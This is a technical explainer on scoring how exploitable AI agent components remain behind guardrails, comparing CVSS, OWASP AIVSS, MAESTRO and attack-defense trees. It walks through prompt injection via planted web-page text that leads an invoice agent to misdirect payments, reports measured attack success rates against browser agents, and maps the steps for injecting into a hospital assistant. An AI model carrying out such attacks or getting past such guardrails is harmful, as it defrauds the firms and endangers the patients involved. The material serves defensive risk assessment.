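# Scoring how exploitable a system's components remain once guardrails are deployed

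## Exploitability, guardrails and residual risk

Many AI systems now in use are agents, which connect a language model to tools, memory, document sources and sometimes human approvers so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. An attacker can target any of these components. Guardrails, such as filters or approval steps, protect most of them and change how easily an attack succeeds. Residual exploitability is how easy a component is to attack while its guardrails are on. Security teams can rarely fix everything at once, so they estimate residual exploitability to decide what to fix first.

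Engineers call the protections guardrails. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the term narrowly, for a filter that inspects user inputs or model outputs and allows or blocks them. The filter may itself be a general-purpose language model following written instructions. A wider definition suits agents better, covering any control around a model or tool that blocks, alters or holds back inputs, outputs or actions, including a person who must approve a payment.

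### A small agent and its guardrails

Consider an agent that pays invoices for a small firm. A web reader fetches suppliers' pages, a language model reads them and decides what to do, a memory keeps notes from one task to the next, and a payment tool sends the money. An analyst can draw this as a graph, with one node for each component and an arrow wherever text or commands pass between two of them. The person who approves payments is a node too, because an attacker can deceive a person. Guardrails stand in square brackets:

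```
web reader
    |    [input filter]
    v
model [prompt instructions]  <-->  memory
    |    [output check]
    v
human approver [approval step]
    |    [tool permissions]
    v
payment tool
```

The input filter examines each page before the model sees it. The prompt instructions are standing text in which the developer tells the model, for instance, to treat web pages as information and never as orders. The output check examines the model's output, and the tool permissions determine what the payment tool will do, regardless of what the model requests. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security practitioners, covers most of these guardrails and adds two more: training that makes the model resistant to attack, and logs that let an operator reconstruct what the agent did.

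Prompt injection is the attack that matters most for such an agent. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Someone who can add text to a page the agent will read can therefore plant instructions there, perhaps hidden from human visitors. If the model follows them, the damage usually appears further along the graph. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical consequence as an unintended and possibly dangerous tool action, which here would be a payment to the wrong account.

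Guardrails act on this sequence at different points. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) separates controls that make a component harder to reach, controls that make it harder to exploit once reached, and controls that limit the damage. An input filter that discards the hostile page keeps it from reaching the model. Prompt instructions do not block the page, but they may lead the model to ignore the text planted in it. A cap of $500 on each payment reduces how much the thief can take, but does not change how often the planted text arrives or works.

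Exploitability is about how much effort an attack takes and how likely it is to succeed, so the cap does not change it. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave harm out of their component scores for a related reason. The same intermediate step, such as taking over a user's session, can lead to several goals, so an analyst who scored harm at every step would count it more than once. They also leave out logs, alerts and after-the-fact audits, which shorten the time an intruder has and reduce the eventual loss but do not make it harder to carry out a single successful attack.

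Whether a control prevents an attack or only limits the damage can depend on the attacker's goal, so an analyst has to state that goal before deciding what the control does. For example, a permission that restricts payments to known suppliers stops an attacker who wants money sent to a stranger, but only limits the damage from one who wants the firm to waste money.

### Node risk and attenuation

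Risk managers distinguish the risk before anyone has acted on it from the risk that is left over. NIST's *Inherent Risk*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the first: the risk to an organisation when management has done nothing directed at changing its severity. NIST's *residual risk* entry covers the second, the portion that remains after security measures are in place. Ghosh and colleagues define risk itself as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe, given the context and the controls. For a single node of an agent, a simple way to write that combination is a product:

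node risk = reach probability × attack success given the guardrail × impact

Reach probability is the chance that hostile content arrives at the node at all. Attack success is the share of arriving attacks that achieve their goal, and impact is the harm that follows when one does. The first two factors belong to exploitability. A separate quantity, attenuation, expresses what the guardrail has done to the middle factor:

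attenuation = 1 − (attack success with the guardrail ÷ attack success without it)

Suppose the invoice agent's model reads a page with planted instructions in 2% of tasks. It obeys them 30% of the time without a guardrail and 6% of the time with one, and each successful attack costs the firm $5,000. The guardrail lowers the risk per task from an inherent $30 to a residual 0.02 × 0.06 × $5,000 = $6, and the attenuation is 1 − 0.06/0.30 = 0.8. The $500 cap on payments then lowers the residual risk to 60 cents, but the attacker still succeeds with 6% of the pages. An analyst who reported only this fall in risk would hide that the model is as easy to subvert as it was before the cap.

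An input filter lowers reach if the analyst draws it separately from the model. If the analyst tests the two together as one node, the filter instead lowers attack success, and its effect is included in the attenuation. Either convention works, but using both for the same filter counts its benefit twice and makes the node look safer than it is.

Published terms do not always match these. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of agents in business settings, defines a guardrail's "residual risk" as the fraction of risky runs in which the final action still breaks policy. That fraction does not account for impact, so it is closer to residual attack success than to residual risk in NIST's sense. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), by contrast, bases repair priority on exposure, attacker feasibility, impact, the maturity of defenses, and observability,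 meaning whether the organisation can reconstruct an incident afterwards. Observability is useful in a priority score, but it does not belong in an exploitability score, for the same reason that logs do not.

An attenuation figure also means little without the rate of false refusals, because a filter that blocks every page has an attenuation of 1 but leaves the agent useless. *LatentRiskBench* therefore pairs its residual figure with a false-positive rate, the share of matched harmless runs that the guardrail blocks, rewrites or escalates without need. The instructions for the judge-model guardrails come from a constrained optimisation, which fixes a ceiling on the rate of missed attacks and then looks for the instructions that let the most harmless requests through while staying under it. The ceiling must also hold with high probability given the limited data used for calibration.

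### The CVSS exploitability score

Often nobody has measured attack success, so analysts use a scoring system instead, usually the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 and is maintained by FIRST, a US non-profit. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification of November 2023 defines the current version, 4.0. Much work on AI systems still uses version 3.1, partly because the great majority of public vulnerability records are still scored in that version, as Nagaraja and Bahsi note of the records they use.

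Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, every flaw gets a base score made of two parts. The impact part covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The exploitability part comes from four metrics, each with a small set of permitted values and a fixed weight for each value:

| Metric | What it captures | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
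| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | The access the attacker must already hold | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The weights for privileges apply where the flaw affects only resources under the same security authority as the flawed component. Where the effects cross that boundary, low and high privileges count 0.68 and 0.5. The exploitability sub-score is then

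E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

For the invoice agent, an analyst might reason that the attacker works over the network, needs no special conditions or account with the firm, and doesn't need anyone else to act, because the agent fetches pages by itself. That gives E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest value the formula allows. A total loss of integrity with no loss of confidentiality or availability adds an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is a base score of 7.5, which FIRST labels "high". If the analyst had rated attack complexity as high, E would be 2.22 and the base score 5.9, or "medium".

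E has no fixed relation to an attack success rate, so the drop from 3.89 to 2.22 does not imply a 43% fall in successful attacks. The group responsible for CVSS sorted real vulnerabilities into severity classes and then, with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, adjusted the formula until its output roughly agreed with the classes, accepting deviations of up to half a point. The weights therefore encode expert judgments about severity. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, notes a related caution in version 3.1 that CVSS measures severity and should not be the only tool for assessing risk.

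CVSS accounts for guardrails in its environmental metrics. Base scores assume an attacker who already knows the target's general configuration and default defenses. To account for protections specific to one site, the analyst can replace any of the four exploitability values with a "modified" one and recompute the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives an example of a flaw with a base score of 9.3, which falls to 8.7 behind a firewall and to 7.7 when an intrusion prevention system with a validated signature for that flaw is added. The base score therefore roughly corresponds to inherent risk and the environmental score to residual risk.

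### Assigned and measured discounts

An error in the discount can change the order of repairs. The invoice agent's model has an inherent risk of $30 per task, and we can suppose that its memory, which has no guardrail, has a risk of $10. If the analyst estimates the attenuation of the model's guardrail at 0.8, the model's residual risk is $6 and the firm repairs the memory first. If the true attenuation is 0.4, the residual risk is $18 and the firm should have started with the model. The order changes at an attenuation of two thirds. Ignoring guardrails altogether is no safer, because the firm would then repair the model first even when its guardrail works well.

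Organisations commonly keep such estimates in a risk register, a running list of what could go wrong. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording likelihood and impact there so that managers can set priorities later. If an analyst discounts a score too much for guardrails, the recorded likelihood will be too low, and a manager reading the entry has no obvious reason to doubt it. The error spreads further when analysts combine node scores along the routes an attacker could take, as in attack graphs.

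The simpler of the two ways to get the discount is to assign it. An analyst might halve the score of a node with an input filter, either on their own judgment or because a published scoring rule prescribes it. This needs no experiment and may be the only option early in a design, before there is a system to test. But the number reflects a belief about a category of guardrail. FIRST does not list which protections justify which changes in a CVSS score. It leaves that decision to each organisation and recommends validating a control before lowering any score because of it.

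The other way is to measure the discount by running attacks with the guardrail off and then on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this for agents that operate a web browser, using an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with an older set and 1.4% with an improved set. These rates imply an attenuation, or proportional reduction in attack success, of about 0.05 for the old safeguards and 0.83 for the new. Across the four models compared, attenuation ranged from 0.05 to 0.22 with the old set and from 0.80 to 0.86 with the new. A fixed discount of 0.5 for having safeguards would have greatly overstated the effect of the old set and understated that of the new one.

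The same results show why nodes should not be ranked by attenuation. The improved safeguards cut attack success by a larger proportion on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Opus 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 remained the easier target, at 1.9% against 1.4%, because it had started from 13.8%. The node-risk product should therefore use the residual rate.

A measured attack success rate can also make a guardrail look too effective, since it holds only for the attacks and setting that produced it. For the newer Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. An analyst who applied the browser figure to another kind of tool would again be assigning a discount without measuring it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, notes that guardrails trained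 on past attacks may fail to recognise new ones. A static test can miss that failure, because it replays a fixed set of attacks that were not designed against the guardrail being tested. An adaptive attack, which is revised to get past the guardrail, is more likely to expose it.

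## Fixed discounts for mitigations: OWASP AIVSS and MAESTRO

An analyst with no test results can take the discount for a guardrail from a published rule. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes one in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The analyst starts with a flaw's CVSS score, raises it to reflect what the agent can do, and then multiplies the result by 1.00, 0.83 or 0.67, depending on the strength of the mitigations. OWASP uses "mitigation" to mean anything that lowers the risk, including guardrails.

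Huang (2026) announced AIVSS version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The security company Spektion still called 0.8 the current version in mid-2026, and no later version seems to have appeared since.

### The AIVSS calculation

The assessor first needs a base score under CVSS version 4.0. OWASP does not accept version 3.1 scores, because the two versions' metrics are not directly comparable. Version 4.0 separates harm to the component under attack from harm to systems beyond it. When assessors score harm to other systems, OWASP asks them to consider every system that a hijacked agent could reach through its tools, delegated tasks and messages to other agents.

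The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors. In condensed form, the criteria are:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed paths | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some write access, tightly scoped or allowlisted | Broad tools with high authority |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for retrieval and questions | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
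| Context | Ignores its environment | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive decisions |
| Non-determinism | Deterministic | Bounded variance with strict guardrails | High variance, weak guards |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs |
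| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known partners | Complex orchestration |
| Self-modification | Static | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change tools, control flow or code |

The sum of the ten ratings determines how much of the gap between the base score and 10 the agent's capabilities fill:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

OWASP justifies the uplift with the example of a database flaw. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent might use it to read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. Assessors use 0.97 by default, on the reasoning that attacks on agents are often plain text and a demonstration takes little work to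 turn into a real attack.

The last step brings in the mitigations:

AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and reads off a severity band. The bands match those of CVSS: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical from 9.0. Three levels of mitigation are available:

| Mitigation | Test | Factor |
|---|---|---|
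| None or weak | Mitigations are absent or ineffective | 1.00 |
| Partial | Some exist, but they are incomplete, not reliably enforceable, or not validated under realistic adversarial conditions | 0.83 |
| Strong | Effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real operation; they fail closed where applicable | 0.67 |

A guardrail that fails closed blocks the action when its check fails. The default factor is 1.00 because OWASP considers mitigations in agent systems often incomplete, bypassable or unvalidated. An assessor who wants a lower factor has to show that the mitigations work.

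The floor of 0.67 limits the reduction to about a third. OWASP sets a floor because agents behave in emergent and non-deterministic ways, which even validated mitigations cannot fully anticipate or suppress. That explains why the floor should be above zero, but it would support 0.5 or 0.2 equally well. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional anchor, chosen by consensus among the framework's designers, and plans to calibrate it as organisations report how effective their mitigations are.

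Those reports would have to include attacks that failed. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with OWASP's separate list of the top ten risks for language-model applications, which for the first time drew partly on recorded incidents, 6,639 of them. Prompt injection kept first place although the records contained few cases of it. OWASP attributes the shortage to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach public databases. If that is right, a low incident count could mean either that a guardrail is strong or that few people attacked the system, and an analyst can't tell which from the count alone.

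### The tool-misuse example

In the first of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker enters malicious instructions through the user interface of an internet-facing agent. The agent can use a company's internal code-generation tools, acts on the instructions and infects internal systems. The base score is 9.4. The agent gets 1 on eight of the factors and 0.5 on the other two, persistence and self-modification, because it remembers only the current session and can update settings but not rewrite its own code. With a factor sum of 9.0 and the default threat multiplier, the calculation runs:

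```
uplift               = (10 - 9.4) x 0.90 x 0.97 = 0.52

no/weak mitigation   = (9.4 + 0.52) x 1.00 = 9.9   Critical
partial mitigation   = (9.4 + 0.52) x 0.83 = 8.2   High
strong mitigation    = (9.4 + 0.52) x 0.67 = 6.6   Medium
```

OWASP gives only the 9.9, since all its examples use the default factor.

Version 0.5 would have scored the same inputs differently. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, describes the older formula, in which the assessor averages the base score and the factor sum, then applies the two multipliers. For tool misuse with no mitigation, that gives (9.4 + 9.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 8.9, which is lower than the flaw's CVSS score. In version 0.8, the agent's capabilities can only raise the base score, and only the mitigation factor can bring the result below it. AIVSS scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

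### Ceilings on mitigated findings

The base and uplift together never exceed 10. A finding with strong mitigations can therefore score at most 6.7, which is Medium, and one with partial mitigations can score at most 8.3, which is High. No flaw, however severe, can be rated Critical once an assessor accepts that partial mitigations exist.

With no mitigation, seven of OWASP's ten examples are Critical and three are High. Applying the factor for partial mitigation to all ten makes eight High and two Medium. Applying the factor for strong mitigation makes all ten Medium, with scores between 4.7 and 6.7. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within one band as equivalent for prioritisation, so a team with strong mitigations everywhere could not use AIVSS to decide what to fix first.

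When findings have different mitigations, the mitigation labels can determine which finding a team fixes first. In goal manipulation, the mildest of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the aims of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. This scores 7.1 (High) without mitigation. Tool misuse, which gives an attacker a route into the team's internal systems, scores 6.6 (Medium) with strong mitigation, so the team would fix the inaccurate answers first. That order is sensible if the guardrail stops 99% of attacks on the tools, and probably wrong if it stops 40%. An assessor could call the guardrail strong in either case, because OWASP sets no minimum rate.

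The band can also affect whether an agent ships. OWASP proposes that a committee use AIVSS scores and its own judgment to classify each agent's risk as high, moderate or low before release. The classification determines how much review and testing the agent gets, so an overly generous mitigation label could reduce the testing that would have revealed the error.

### One multiplier for exploitability and impact

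The mitigation factor multiplies the entire score, and the CVSS base score combines exploitability with impact. OWASP intends this, since it credits mitigations that reduce either one. For the invoice agent, an input filter and a $500 cap on payments could both qualify as strong and earn the same reduction, although only the filter affects exploitability. A mitigated AIVSS score is therefore a rough measure of residual risk, and an analyst can't recover residual exploitability from it.

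Applying the discount to the whole score does no harm when the score is a product, such as node risk, because cutting attack success by a third also cuts the risk by a third. A CVSS score is not such a product. Version 3.1 illustrates the difference because its formula adds exploitability and impact, although OWASP does not accept its scores. The invoice agent's 7.5 came from 3.89 for exploitability and 3.60 for impact. Multiplying the total by 0.67 gives 5.0, while multiplying only the exploitability part gives about 6.2. The second figure is fairer for a filter that makes successful attacks rarer but leaves their harm unchanged.

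### Arithmetic on ordinal scores

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring the distances between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent the same difference in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and OWASP advises against averaging scores across findings. But the formula treats the numbers as measurements when it subtracts the base score from 10, adds up ten ranked ratings as if every half point were worth the same, and takes a percentage off the total. A percentage reduction, such as a third, has a clear meaning only on a scale with equal steps and a true zero.

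The CVSS input has the same weakness, because its scoring procedure does not make a flaw with a score of 8 twice as bad as one with a score of 4. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes how version 4.0 produces a base score. The assessor picks a value for each of eleven metrics from a fixed ordered set, and the combination falls into a class. A lookup table gives the score of the most severe combination in that class, and a correction lowers it for milder ones.

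This affects which finding ranks first. Suppose someone squared every score and divided it by ten. The scale would still run from 0 to 10 and the unmitigated findings would stay in the same order, so on an ordinal reading nothing would have changed. Tool misuse would go from 9.92 to 9.85 and goal manipulation from 7.08 to 5.01. Strong mitigation would then lower tool misuse to 6.6, still well ahead of goal manipulation, whereas on the original scale it fell behind. If the band limits were converted in the same way, both findings would be in High. Goal manipulation ranked first on the original scale only because of the spacing between the scores, which OWASP tells assessors not to rely on.

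The AIVSS team is drafting a companion approach that uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which an assessor follows a decision tree to a recommended action. The tree can use ranked answers without multiplying them, and it may eventually take over part of the assessment. OWASP intends it to complement the AIVSS bands and does not plan to replace them.

### Guardrails that count twice

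Some guardrails lower an AIVSS score before the assessor applies the mitigation factor. Strict guardrails lower the non-determinism rating from 1 to 0.5. An allowlist, which restricts the agent to named tools or actions, also lowers the tools rating from 1 to 0.5. Requiring a person to approve every action lowers the autonomy rating to 0. An assessor who then uses the same controls to justify a mitigation factor of 0.67 counts them twice.

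How much this matters depends on the base score. In the tool-misuse example, adding all three controls lowers the factor sum from 9.0 to 7.0, but the unmitigated score drops only from 9.9 to 9.8 because the base score is already within 0.6 of the maximum. The score with strong mitigation stays at 6.6.

Goal manipulation has a base score of 2.1, so most of its score is uplift. Strict guardrails and human approval would lower the factor sum from 6.5 to 5.5 and the score from 7.1 to 6.3, which moves the finding from High to Medium even without a mitigation discount. Crediting the two controls only through a mitigation factor of 0.67 gives 4.7, and crediting them both ways gives 4.2. The double count is largest for flaws that score low under CVSS but become serious because of what the agent can do, which are the flaws AIVSS is meant to catch.

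An assessor can also count a guardrail a third time, through the base score. In the goal-manipulation example, OWASP rates attack complexity as high because the attacker has to shift the assistant's goal without triggering safety filters, so the base score already reflects those filters. An assessor who also credited them under non-determinism and in the mitigation factor would count the same control three times.

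OWASP's four-step procedure does not check for this overlap. Its remediation advice makes the overlap more likely, because for findings with a large uplift it recommends reducing autonomy, restricting tools, shortening memory and adding human oversight, all of which change the factors. A team could avoid the overlap by rating the ten factors and attack complexity as though the guardrails were off, and crediting the guardrails only in the mitigation factor. It would also have to document this convention so that the next assessor follows it.

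### The case for a fixed discount

The rule is still useful because an assessor can apply it in minutes, and a security team with hundreds of findings can't run attacks against each one. Two assessors who agree on the inputs will get the same score, and a reviewer who disagrees with it can see which input to dispute.

The rule also rightly requires teams to show that their mitigations work. A team that has never tested its filter against a determined attacker cannot claim 0.67, which gives it a reason to run the test. However, OWASP is inconsistent about how to score an untested filter. In explaining the default, it tells assessors to assume no or weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated mitigations. But its definition of partial mitigation, which gets 0.83, includes controls that nobody has validated. Under that definition, an untested filter lowers the score for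 tool misuse from 9.9 to 8.2, which takes it out of the Critical band. Assuming no or weak mitigation is safer, and an organisation that adopts AIVSS should state explicitly that this is how it scores untested controls.

Even a validated control is scored by a label rather than by its measured effect. The older browser safeguards that Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 4.5, with an attenuation of about 0.05, might well be labeled partial mitigation and receive a 17% reduction. The label also doesn't account for false refusals, so a filter that rejects every web page could qualify as strong mitigation.

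*Beyond the Mandate* avoids these difficulties by applying no mitigation discount. It ranks the threats to the payments protocol by inherent risk and rates eight of them High. This suits the analysis of a protocol, because many organisations will deploy it with different guardrails. But a firm deciding what to fix in its own agent needs to know how much its guardrails already reduce the risk.

### MAESTRO's effective risk

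MAESTRO is a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, for finding where an agent system is open to attack. OWASP suggests using MAESTRO to identify risks and AIVSS to score them. But MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology* has its own formula for ranking threats, with much larger discounts for mitigations than AIVSS gives.

The analyst rates a threat's severity from Low to Critical and its likelihood from Unlikely to Very Likely, and looks up the combination in a matrix to get a risk level. The levels convert to numbers, from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical. The analyst then allows for existing mitigations:

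effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

Implementation status is 0 if there is no mitigation, 0.5 if one exists but is incomplete, untested or has known gaps, and 1 if it is fully deployed, tested and operational. A Critical threat has an effective risk of 4 × 0.5 = 2 with a partial mitigation, equivalent to Medium, and 0 with a complete one.

| State of the mitigation | Share of score left, AIVSS | Tool misuse, AIVSS | Share of score left, MAESTRO | A Critical threat, MAESTRO |
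|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Partial | 0.83 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Complete or strong | 0.67 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |

A team using both methods could get opposite repair priorities. Under MAESTRO, a Critical threat behind a fully deployed and tested filter scores 0, below the 1 given to a Low threat with no mitigation. Under AIVSS, tool misuse with strong mitigation still scores 6.6, above any unmitigated finding in the Low band. The two methods use similar tests for a good control, but AIVSS removes a third of the score while MAESTRO removes all of it, and neither discount is based on measurements of guardrails.

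An effective risk of zero is hard to justify for prompt injection, because a working filter typically lets some attacks through. Implementation status measures how completely a team has deployed a control, which reveals little about how many attacks the control stops. MAESTRO has a separate effectiveness scale, on which "low" means a marginal reduction in risk, but analysts use it to choose which mitigations to build next, and the effective-risk formula omits it. Taken literally, the formula gives an effective risk of zero for a fully deployed and tested control of low effectiveness. It gives the same result for an audit log, because MAESTRO counts detection as a type of mitigation and the formula doesn't distinguish between types.

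Where several mitigations address the same threat, the analyst uses the highest status among them. Three partially deployed filters still give a status of 0.5, so nobody can reach a very low score by adding weak controls. The rule is less cautious once one control is complete, because the others then make no difference. As an exception, MAESTRO requires the analyst to treat the status as partial if a fully deployed mitigation addresses only one of the ways the threat can occur. For the invoice agent, a filter that checks suppliers' web pages but not their emails would count as 0.5 even if it worked perfectly. The exception accounts for attacks that never reach the filter, but not for those that reach it and get through.

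Double counting is more direct here than in AIVSS, because MAESTRO defines likelihood as the chance of exploitation given current controls. Suppose an analyst would rate a fraudulent payment as High in severity and Likely without the input filter, which makes the risk Critical, or 4. With an incomplete filter, the analyst might lower the likelihood to Possible, which reduces the risk to High, or 3. Multiplying by the filter's status of 0.5 then gives an effective risk of 1.5. Counting the filter only through its status would have given 2.

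MAESTRO warns that the formula is a starting point for prioritisation. It distinguishes effective risk from residual risk, a broader judgment that also considers factors such as the attacker's motivation and whether anyone would detect the attack. A threat with an effective risk of zero can still carry residual risk if the mitigation depends on an assumption that may stop being true, such as that nobody will change the firewall rules. Residual risk goes into the risk register and executive reports. Effective risk is used for ranking mitigations and for automated dashboards, so a team sees the zero when deciding what to fix first.

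### Adversa's AIRQ

A rating scheme from the security vendor Adversa AI shows how an assigned discount can look like a measured one. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) announced the AI Risk Quadrant, which rates agents on their attack surface (A), defense controls (D) and blast radius (B, the damage a hijacked agent could do). The scheme combines these as B × (A·D/7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5), where a higher result is better. An automated pipeline of AI models derives the ratings from public documents and published research, without running its own attacks, and Adversa has low confidence in its ratings of input and output guardrails. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rates 100 agents this way and reports that sandboxing, which confines an agent's code to a restricted environment, cuts residual risk by roughly 2.6 times. This figure comes from comparing the ratings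 of different agents, not from attacking the same agent with and without a sandbox. The rating rules already give a sandboxed agent a lower blast radius and a higher defense score, so at least part of the reduction is built in. Readers can't work out how large that part is, because the published formula alone does not yield the 2.6 and neither the report nor the methodology defines "residual risk". The 2.6 is therefore not a sound estimate of how much a sandbox reduces attack success.

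## Guardrails as changes to CVSS metrics: a hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi discount only exploitability, whereas AIVSS and MAESTRO discount a score that combines exploitability with impact. They express each control as a change to one or more of the four CVSS exploitability metrics, recompute the exploitability sub-score E, and add impact only at the end. They apply this method to a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The assistant consists of a web application, a language model, a store of health records, outside resources such as translators and medical knowledge bases, and an orchestrator, the software that plans tasks and passes data between the other parts.

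### Attack-defense trees

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it, so its boxes are actions, whereas the boxes in the invoice agent's graph were components. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) describes an extended version that attaches countermeasures to the steps they oppose. In this analysis, a countermeasure completely defeats its step. If a firewall opposes an outside attack on a server, an analyst looking for the attacker's cheapest route deletes the outside attack and compares the remaining routes. That amounts to an attenuation of 1, the same assumption that gives some MAESTRO threats an effective risk of zero. Nagaraja and Bahsi instead keep the step in the tree and let the defense make it harder.

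The attacker has three possible goals, each with its own tree: interfering with medical decisions, leaking health records, and cutting off access to those records. A typical route to a goal has two stages. The attacker first meets the preconditions, such as gaining control over what reaches the model. In the execution step, the attacker carries out the attack that these preconditions make possible.

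Simple rules combine the E scores. Where any one of several steps is enough (OR), the result is the maximum, because the attacker will choose the easiest. Where the attacker needs all of them (AND), the result is the minimum, because the hardest step sets the difficulty. The minimum also applies where steps must happen in a fixed order, a relation that *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) formalised. A complete path therefore scores

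E(path) = min(E(preconditions), E(execution))

Taking the minimum has a practical advantage over multiplying probabilities, because multiplying requires knowing how the steps depend on one another. Kordy and colleagues warn that their bottom-up calculation does not work for probabilities when a tree contains dependent actions.

Attack complexity carries over from the preconditions to the execution step. Each precondition has low or high complexity. If more of them are low than high, the execution step gets low complexity. Otherwise, including in a tie, it gets high. The reasoning is that an attacker who gets in reliably has a more stable position for the next step than one who depends on rare timing. The other three metrics don't carry over because they describe what the execution step itself requires, and carrying them over would count the same obstacle twice.

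### The prompt-injection branch

Because the method is meant for designs that nobody can attack yet, the scores come from flaws in other products. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a similar flaw in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known software vulnerabilities, and copy its metric values. If several flaws fit, they use the most exploitable one. For prompt injection aimed at medical decisions, this gives:

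```
Prompt injection (ordered path: minimum)             3.89
  |
  +-- 1. Control what reaches the model (OR: maximum) 3.89
  |        steal a user's login                      2.84
  |        take over a user's computer               3.89
  |        be a malicious user                       2.84
  |        steal a session or API key                2.07
  |        intercept the web session                 2.22
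  |
  +-- 2. Inject instructions (OR: maximum)            3.89
           directly, in the prompt                   3.89
           indirectly, through a tool or source      3.89
```

Taking over a computer scores 3.89, the highest value the formula allows, so the preconditions as a whole score 3.89. All five preconditions except interception have low complexity, so the execution step gets low complexity and also scores 3.89. The path score is the lower of these two scores, which is again 3.89. A total loss of integrity adds 3.60, giving a base score of 7.5 (High).

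This result depends heavily on the choice of stand-ins. One of the three flaws behind the computer-takeover score, *CVE-2025-53770* in the US National Vulnerability Database, affects Microsoft SharePoint Server. An attacker can reach such a server over the network, but malware on a clinician's laptop often needs someone to open a file. Rating user interaction as "required" would lower the takeover step to at most 2.84, and the branch would start at 6.5 instead of 7.5.

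The CVEs used as stand-ins for injection also involve systems that differ from the hospital's. The direct injection flaw is in an email-writing service, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail*. The indirect injection flaw is in a Gmail component of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* marks that record as disputed because the supplier blames the code-execution problem on user-written code.

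### Controls as metric changes

The next step is to translate each control into new metric values. Rows that begin with "plus" show the score with the preceding control also in place.

| Attacker's step | Control | Metric change | E | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a login | Multi-factor authentication | Privileges low → high | 2.84 → 1.23 | 3 |
| | plus short-lived session tokens | Complexity low → high | 0.71 | 2 |
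| Take over a computer | Endpoint protection | Complexity low → high | 3.89 → 2.22 | 2 |
| | plus tying sessions to approved devices | Privileges none → low | 1.62 | 3 |
| Be a malicious user | Role-based permissions | Privileges low → high | 2.84 → 1.23 | 2 |
| Steal a key | Narrower permissions for each key | Privileges low → high | 2.07 → 0.90 | 2 |
| Intercept a session | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | Privileges none → low | 2.22 → 1.62 | 2 |
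| | plus certificates on both sides | Privileges low → high | 0.71 | 3 |
| Inject instructions | Separate channels for data and instructions | Complexity low → high | 3.89 → 2.22 | 1 |
| | or rewriting and normalising inputs | Complexity low → high | 3.89 → 2.22 | 2 |
| | or rules and filters against overriding instructions | Complexity low → high | 3.89 → 2.22 | 2–3 |
| | plus human approval of high-impact actions | User interaction none → required | 1.62 | 4 |

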